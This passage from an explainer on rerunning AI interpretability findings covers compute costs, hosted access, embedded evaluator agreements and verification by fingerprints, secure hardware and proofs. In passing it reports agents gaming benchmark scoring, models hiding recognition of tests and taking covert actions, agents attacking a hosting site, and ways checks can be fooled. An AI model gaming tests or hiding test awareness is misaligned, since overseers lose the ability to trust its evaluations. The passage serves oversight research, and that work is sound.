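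A reviewer can rerun the experiment on a smaller model of the same family. Gemma 3, for example, comes in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion weights, all with published dictionaries, so the reviewer can check whether an effect holds as the model grows. Head and feature numbers don't carry over between sizes, so the reviewer has to find the matching components again. A result on a smaller model can strengthen or weaken the original claim, but it can't confirm a figure such as 87%.

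The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers change the internals of large open-weight models without hosting them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works with the Python package NNsight. The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch style, and NNsight turns it into a graph of the requested reads and changes. NDIF runs the graph on a model it has already loaded across several GPUs, so users share one copy in memory. The same code can run locally on a small model first.

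Access to NDIF is free with a registered key, and the hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. Its home page also lists gpt-oss-20B, and according to that page, users can deploy other models on demand, including individual checkpoints. The largest model listed there is Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 810 GB at two bytes per weight and would otherwise need a whole H200 node. It is still only about a seventh the size of Kimi K3.

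A reviewer using a shared service doesn't control the hardware or the batches, so the tolerance has to allow for rounding differences. They also depend on NDIF to load the right weights. Since NNsight can read a model's parameters, the reviewer can compare a few of them with the public files before starting.

### Experiments designed to be cheap to repeat

Chen and colleagues kept each experiment small. Their agents worked on ten problems, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in models of about 2 to 7 billion weights. Each proposed method had a training budget of about 30 minutes on one H200.

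The agents proposed 1,660 methods. Retraining them all would take about 830 GPU-hours, or $2,900 at Hyperbolic's price. A reviewer could retrain only the ten winning methods in five GPU-hours, for about $17, or $52 with three seeds each. Scoring the trained models costs extra. Finding the winning methods cost much more, up to $9,600, because five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours at $4 an hour.

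Chen and colleagues also made the package easier to rerun. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze that text before anyone saw a result. A second Claude model compared the text with the code and rejected the submission if the text left out something a reader would need to repeat the method. Approval applied only to that version of the code. The code and benchmarks are public.

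They found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent sessions they monitored and excluded those sessions. In some, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. Where compute allows, rerunning the method with new seeds would usually expose this.

Chen and colleagues repeated one winning method from each of ten problems on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. All ten methods kept their advantage, but the largest model had only 14 billion weights. Wen and colleagues, whose agents had worked with models of 0.5 and 4 billion weights, tried one of the resulting methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they implemented it poorly for the new setting, but this shows why a result from small models needs at least one large-scale repeat before anyone applies it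 to a large model.

These were training experiments with benchmark scores, so an interpretability agent would need a slightly different plan. It could develop a claim on a small public model with a fixed compute limit for each test, then spend the remaining money on a single test of the finished claim in the large model.

### Who can afford a rerun

One view is that cost is no longer a serious barrier. Automated reviewers have made the labour cheap, and recomputing the headline number and its controls would cost about $50 even on a trillion-weight model. The argument is weaker where it relies on falling prices, because rents for powerful GPUs have been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

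*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices from October 2024 to November 2026. The median for the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Reruns small enough for old GPUs have therefore become cheaper, and those that need the newest GPUs have become more expensive. Better software matters more than either trend, given the 28-fold difference between Goodfire's system and a naive one.

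Sceptics argue that outsiders can't realistically check work on the largest models. Besides money, a reviewer needs GPUs, which can be hard to find, and engineers who can modify a model server. Goodfire used ten nodes for one dictionary, and when SemiAnalysis looked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. The sceptics are right about the broadest claims. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) calls it prohibitively expensive to understand a frontier model across all the text it trained on, and suggests saving compute by aiming to understand less.

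How hard an experiment is to rerun therefore depends more on the scope of the claim than on the size of the model. A university group could check a named set of heads in a trillion-weight model in a day if it had working code, and could probably afford to rebuild one dictionary. Only Google, Alibaba and a few others will be able to rebuild dictionaries for every layer, so outsiders have to test the published weights on new text.

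A publisher can help by estimating the costs in the manifest and including a script that reruns only the headline number:

```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE, continued
rerun_memory: 0.5 GB for the weights, one GPU
headline_script: headline.py, claim 1 only
headline_cost: 3000 passes, 45000 tokens
controls_cost: 115000 passes, 1.7 million tokens
full_sweep_cost: 2.16 million passes, not run
sweep_substitute: gradient estimates for all 2160 cells, 5 points each
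exact_check: top 50 cells and 300 random cells patched in full
dictionary_rebuild_cost: about 8 GPU-hours each
hosted_option: NNsight version of headline.py included
```

All of these options require a model whose weights the reviewer, or a service such as NDIF, can load.

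## When the model is closed: access and its substitutes

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. If the invented agent had studied one, an outsider could have its complete package and still be unable to re-run the experiment. The container would start and the prompts would match their hashes, but `headline.py` would crash at the line that loads the model. The outsider also couldn't check the hash of the weights without the weights file. The checks a reviewer can run then depend on the access the developer grants, or on methods that make up for missing access.

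### A finding that outsiders can't rerun

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Some write this in their chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes how Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without writing that down. Anthropic used probes trained on contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that turns activations into words. These methods found unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written test awareness.

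Anthropic also suppressed the internal directions linked to test awareness, in this model and in Opus 4.6, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An outsider could repeat only a little of this:

| Part of the work | What a rerun needs | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting answers to test prompts | the prompts and ordinary use of the model | yes, if both are available |
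| The 0.8% figure | raw chains of thought and the counting rule | only if the company shares them |
| The 6.5% figure | activations, the probes and the tool that describes activations | no |
| Suppressing test awareness | changing activations during a run | no |

If Anthropic released the probe's score for every transcript, an outsider could recompute the 6.5% and see how far it depends on the cutoff. They still couldn't tell how often the probe is wrong, and this affects the figure a great deal. Suppose a detector catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If t is the true rate, the share it flags is

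flagged = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Take 6.5% flagged and a detector that catches 90% of real cases. If it wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true rate is about 6.2%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true rate is only

(0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 1.8%.

These error rates are invented, but a reviewer would need the real ones to interpret the result. Measuring them requires running the detector on transcripts whose status is already known, which again requires activations.

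### What each kind of access lets a reviewer rerun

| Access | What a reviewer can rerun | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | all five kinds of rerun, if they can pay | nothing about the model, once the hash matches |
| Hosted internals | new prompts, patching, probes, and dictionary rebuilds if the service returns enough activations | that the host loaded the right weights |
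| The company runs the reviewer's script | the headline number, its controls and new prompts | that the company used the right model and returned everything |
| Embedded evaluator | whatever the agreement allows | for the public, the evaluator's judgement |
| Outputs alone | behaviour that the finding predicts | everything about the internals |

The order is approximate. An embedded evaluator, an outside researcher working inside the company under an access agreement, could do nearly everything the company's staff can, but in practice the agreements allow less.

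NDIF provides hosted access to the internals of open-weight models, and the same method would also let a company offer this for a closed model. A paper from Apollo Research asks for something similar, arguing that if a company steers its model internally during safety tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lists activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access unless the company can show that it is unnecessary or that something else works as well.

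If the company runs the reviewer's script, nobody outside needs access to the model. For the headline number in the invented finding, the script would return two logits for each of three runs on 1,000 prompts. Those 6,000 numbers would reveal far less than a file of activations. The reviewer could send the prompts after the company has published a hash of the weights, so that the company can't pick a checkpoint to suit the prompts. The reviewer could also ask the company to run the same script on GPT-2 small, where anyone can compute the correct answer. A match would show that the company's pipeline works, although a dishonest company could still alter the figures for the closed model.

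A weaker version replaces the rerun with a methodology review, in which outsiders read about the experiment and comment on it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. OpenAI had retrained the models to estimate how much harm a malicious user could do with them. It then asked outsiders to assess the methods and results over several weeks, because few organisations had the infrastructure to repeat the training. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the suggestions it didn't adopt. Outsiders could later download gpt-oss, so the main obstacle to a rerun was infrastructure. With a closed model, even a reviewer who has the infrastructure can't rerun the experiment.

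A reviewer can run some causal experiments using only a model's outputs if the company lets them edit its reasoning. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment shows that the written reasoning affects behaviour, but not which activations are responsible. Ordinary users can't repeat it because they can't edit the reasoning.

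### The 2026 agreements

Outside access was more limited in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and raw chains of thought. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public details could appear in the public one.

In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's laptops and offices. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), they get roughly the same tools as the company's own risk-assessment team.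 Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

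OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | what Anthropic's risk-assessment staff can use |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | selected models and training checkpoints, with compute for independent tests |
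| Goodfire at OpenAI | monitoring and debugging training runs | model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards good results) | sampling from checkpoints; training and test transcripts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | a handful of models with raw chains of thought, including at least one internal-only model |

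Sampling from a checkpoint generates text but doesn't by itself let anyone read or patch activations. Only Goodfire's task centres on model internals, and Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. None of the announced tasks is to repeat an interpretability finding the model's developer has already published. METR could perhaps do this at Anthropic if the risk-assessment staff whose access it shares can run such experiments.

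The right to publish varies as well. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, from its two planned reports, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the researchers can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these permissions to explain its limits "meta-transparency" rights.

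Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in the most detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access as it works, and will report what OpenAI granted or refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for the compute. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the research staff, will get the complete report, including material the public can't see.

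These rules can leave readers with very little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might therefore interpret the same evidence differently, but would need similar access to do so.

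### The complaints and the companies' reasons

The first dispute came within weeks, in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended and said discussions were continuing. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo Research and judged the access too limited to assess the claims it was meant to test. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo Research had said before the dispute that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

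Other complaints concern contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. This matters for reruns because often only the person who ran the experiment knows the layer numbering, the dropped prompts and the abandoned attempts. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't pre-approved, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

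The two sides disagree about what OpenAI originally promised Apollo Research, and it isn't clear which is right. The complaint that OpenAI's access falls short of the September pledge is much stronger, because Transluce says in its own announcement that its terms aren't comparable to employee-level access.

The companies have two main reasons for withholding information. Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it redacted METR's report to avoid speeding up other AI developers. Companies also want time to fix problems before findings are published, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this.

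These are good reasons to withhold weights and full activations, which can expose a model's design and final-layer matrix. They are weaker reasons to refuse a rerun, because a company can run a reviewer's script and return 6,000 numbers without revealing how it trained the model. Apollo Research makes a similar case for isolated environments in which evaluators could work with activations. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If an evaluator keeps the scripts and asks the company to save the outputs, a later evaluator can repeat the work.

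### Activation fingerprints

Sometimes a company and a checker both hold the weights, but want to compare runs without exchanging full activations. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for this called Activation-DiFR. It works as follows:

1. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. It has one column for each number in an activation but only a few rows, which are at right angles to one another.
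2. The company runs the model, multiplies each activation h by P, and sends the short result, Ph. This is the fingerprint.
3. The checker runs the same tokens through their own copy of the model, gets an activation h′, and computes Ph′.
4. The checker measures the distance between the two fingerprints, averages it over many tokens, and compares it with a threshold.

The threshold has to allow for rounding, so the checker sets it by measuring how much honest runs differ on the kinds of GPU that both sides accept.

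For a small example, take activations of four numbers and a matrix with the rows ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1). If the company's activation is (3, 1, 2, 4), its fingerprint is

½(3 + 1 − 2 − 4) = −1 and ½(3 − 1 + 2 − 4) = 0.

If rounding gives the checker (3.01, 1, 2, 4), the fingerprint is (−0.995, 0.005), about 0.007 from the correct one. If the company had used a quantized model and got (3.3, 0.8, 2.1, 3.8), its fingerprint would be (−0.9, 0.4), about 0.41 from the correct one. A threshold of 0.05 separates the two cases easily.

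In tests on real models, the method detected a 4-bit copy from two output tokens with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen faulty run has a larger distance than a randomly chosen honest run more than 99.9% of the time. Fingerprints of this general kind take about 5 to 20 bytes per token, while a full activation from a model with a width of 7,168 takes 14,336 bytes at two bytes per number.

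Because the projection ignores most directions, someone who knows the matrix in advance could alter a stored activation without changing its fingerprint. In the example, adding 1 to all four numbers changes neither part of the fingerprint. For an activation cache, the reviewer should therefore choose the seed only after the publisher has released the file's hash.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe Token-DiFR, which checks generated text. If the server uses seeded sampling like SGLang's, it picks the token with the highest sum of logit and noise, and a checker with the same weights and seed can recompute those sums. Suppose two tokens have sums of 5.22 and 5.20 on the server, but 5.20 and 5.21 on the checker's machine. The checker would get the second token instead of the first, but the first is only 0.01 behind, which looks like rounding. If the server's token were 3 points behind, the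 checker would suspect a different model or different settings.

In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization. Subtler changes are harder to catch. For one model, a tolerance wide enough to accept honest runs from two kinds of GPU made it difficult to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Badash and colleagues object that such tolerances have no formal guarantee and that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes among the rounding differences. Their method reproduces GPU arithmetic on a CPU and needs no tolerance, but the checker has to know which GPU the provider used.

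All of these methods require the checker to hold the weights, so an outsider can't use them to examine a closed model. They are most useful to an embedded evaluator who wants to know whether the model on the test server is the one studied in the finding. If a company publishes fingerprints of its normal and patched runs with the finding, anyone who later gains access can also check whether they get the same activations. Fingerprints are also a good way to check services that host open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison in which some providers of Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of tool calling.

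### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can check a run without giving the reviewer the weights. Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't normally read or change. They can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program they loaded. For a closed model, a check could go like this:

1. The reviewer and the company agree on a program that loads the weights, computes their hash, runs the reviewer's experiment and returns only the permitted numbers.
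2. The company starts the program on secure hardware and loads the weights.
3. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The program attaches the hashes of the weights, the prompts and the results.
4. The reviewer verifies the signature, and checks that the program's hash matches the source code they agreed on.

Only the company holds the weights, but if the hardware is sound, the attestation proves that the agreed code ran on weights with a particular hash and produced these results. It doesn't show that the code measures what the claim describes, or that those weights belong to the model the company sells. The program could help with the second problem by also replaying answers from the company's public service, as Token-DiFR does.

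The reviewer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the company's physical possession of the machine is a weakness. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment to read a server's memory traffic and extract the keys that sign attestations. An attestation is therefore much better evidence when a third party, such as an independent data centre, controls the machine.

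### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then expresses the model's arithmetic as a large system of equations, runs the model, and uses the intermediate values to produce a proof that all the equations hold. By checking the proof, the reviewer can confirm that the committed weights and the stated input give the stated output, without seeing the weights.

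The proof has the same limits as attestation. It can't show that the experiment was good, and someone still has to establish that the committed weights are the right ones. Badash and colleagues also note that such proofs assume deterministic computation, which ordinary GPU runs don't provide.

The main obstacle is cost. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from Llama 2 7B. Another takes 986 seconds to produce commitments and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of the 13-billion-weight version. At the second speed, and ignoring the commitments, the 3,000 passes behind the invented headline number would take

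3,000 × 803 ≈ 2.4 million seconds,

or 28 days. The full 118,000 passes, with the controls, would take three years. Goodfire's system could run the same number through a trillion-weight model in about two minutes. For now, proofs could cover a few prompts from a small model, so a reviewer might ask for them only on prompts picked at random after the company has published all its results.

| Method | What it proves | Who must hold the weights | Main drawback |
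|---|---|---|---|
| Activation fingerprint | this model gives these activations on this text | company and checker | no help to an outsider |
| Token replay | the text fits this model, seed and settings | company and checker | small changes can pass as rounding |
| Secure hardware | the agreed code ran on weights with this hash | company only | trust in the chip and whoever controls it |
| Cryptographic proof | the committed weights give this output | company only | minutes of computing per pass, even for small models |

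### Keeping the model long enough to check it

All these methods depend on the model still existing. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but when a company retires a closed one, outsiders can no longer get even its outputs. Short access agreements create a similar problem. If someone questions a finding after Transluce's six weeks or Apollo Research's four months have ended, the evaluators can't test the objection unless the company restores their access.

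In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This is valuable for reviewers, but it doesn't give outsiders the right to run the old models. It also doesn't cover training checkpoints unless they meet one of those conditions.

Those checkpoints matter because some problems appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. An interpretability finding about how a feature forms during training also depends on the intermediate checkpoints. If the company has deleted them, a reviewer would have to train the model again to check the finding.

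Storage space is a poor reason to delete model checkpoints. A checkpoint of a trillion weights takes 1 TB at one byte per weight, so the 110 PB that Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2's activations would hold 110,000 of them. Security is a better reason, since each extra copy could be stolen. A company could reduce that risk by keeping only the checkpoints cited in its published findings and storing them on machines without an internet connection.

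To make a rerun possible, the company needs to keep the tokenizer, the code that runs the model, the probes and the dictionary along with the weights. A rerun needs the original dictionary because one trained on a different checkpoint may decode the model badly. The company should say how long it will keep all of these, so that reviewers know when a rerun will become impossible.

Even if an intermediate checkpoint survives, an evaluator who confirms or refutes a finding about it may not be able to share the result outside the company. The sample contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025 treat unreleased snapshots and their outputs as confidential and require written approval before publication.

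### Moving the claim to an open-weight model

A reviewer without access can try the same experiment on a model they can download. How much they learn depends on the claim. "Probes can detect test awareness that a model doesn't write down" is a claim about a method, so an open-weight model is a fair test of it. The reviewer could run the probes on transcripts with known labels, measure the false alarms, and see whether suppressing the direction the probes use changes the model's behaviour. If the probes fail there, the method is less general than it seemed.

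Mythos Preview's 6.5% rate of unwritten test awareness doesn't transfer to an open-weight model, because it is specific to Mythos Preview and its training. Probe error rates measured on the open-weight model don't carry over to Mythos Preview either, since probes trained on different activations make different mistakes.

The open-weight model also has to show the behaviour being studied. In Apollo Research's tests, Llama 3.1 405B and several closed models were capable of deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. NDIF hosts the Llama model, so a university group could look for the features or heads involved. But Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. If the group found no sign that Llama recognised tests without saying so in its output, it would have learned little about Mythos Preview. Newer models such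 as Kimi K3 would be a closer comparison, but the group would have to rent several nodes to run one.

The open-weight version is worth producing even if the company will later allow a test on the closed model. Anyone can use it to debug the code and help settle the controls and tolerance in public. The company then only has to change the model and the list of layers and heads. If the result on the closed model differs, reviewers can at least rule out errors that would also have appeared in the open-weight version.

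Suppose the invented agent had found its heads and its repeated-name feature in a closed model and used GPT-2 small as the open-weight version. The manifest for the closed model would need these lines:

```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE, variant: the same agent studies a closed model
subject_model: closed, final checkpoint
weights_hash: sha256:4c7f..., published with the finding
access_claim_1: read and overwrite the outputs of attention heads
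access_claim_2: read activations at one layer, plus the dictionary
reviewer_script: headline.py, run by the company on the reviewer's sentences
returned_to_reviewer: 6000 logits (2 names, 3 runs, 1000 prompts)
pipeline_control: same script on GPT-2 small, stored sentences, 87.0% expected
fingerprints: 8 numbers per token, normal and patched runs
fingerprint_seed: chosen by the reviewer after the cache hash is public
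withheld: weights, full activations, training data
kept_until: 2031-12-31 (weights, tokenizer, dictionary, model code)
open_weight_version: GPT-2 small, full package public
```
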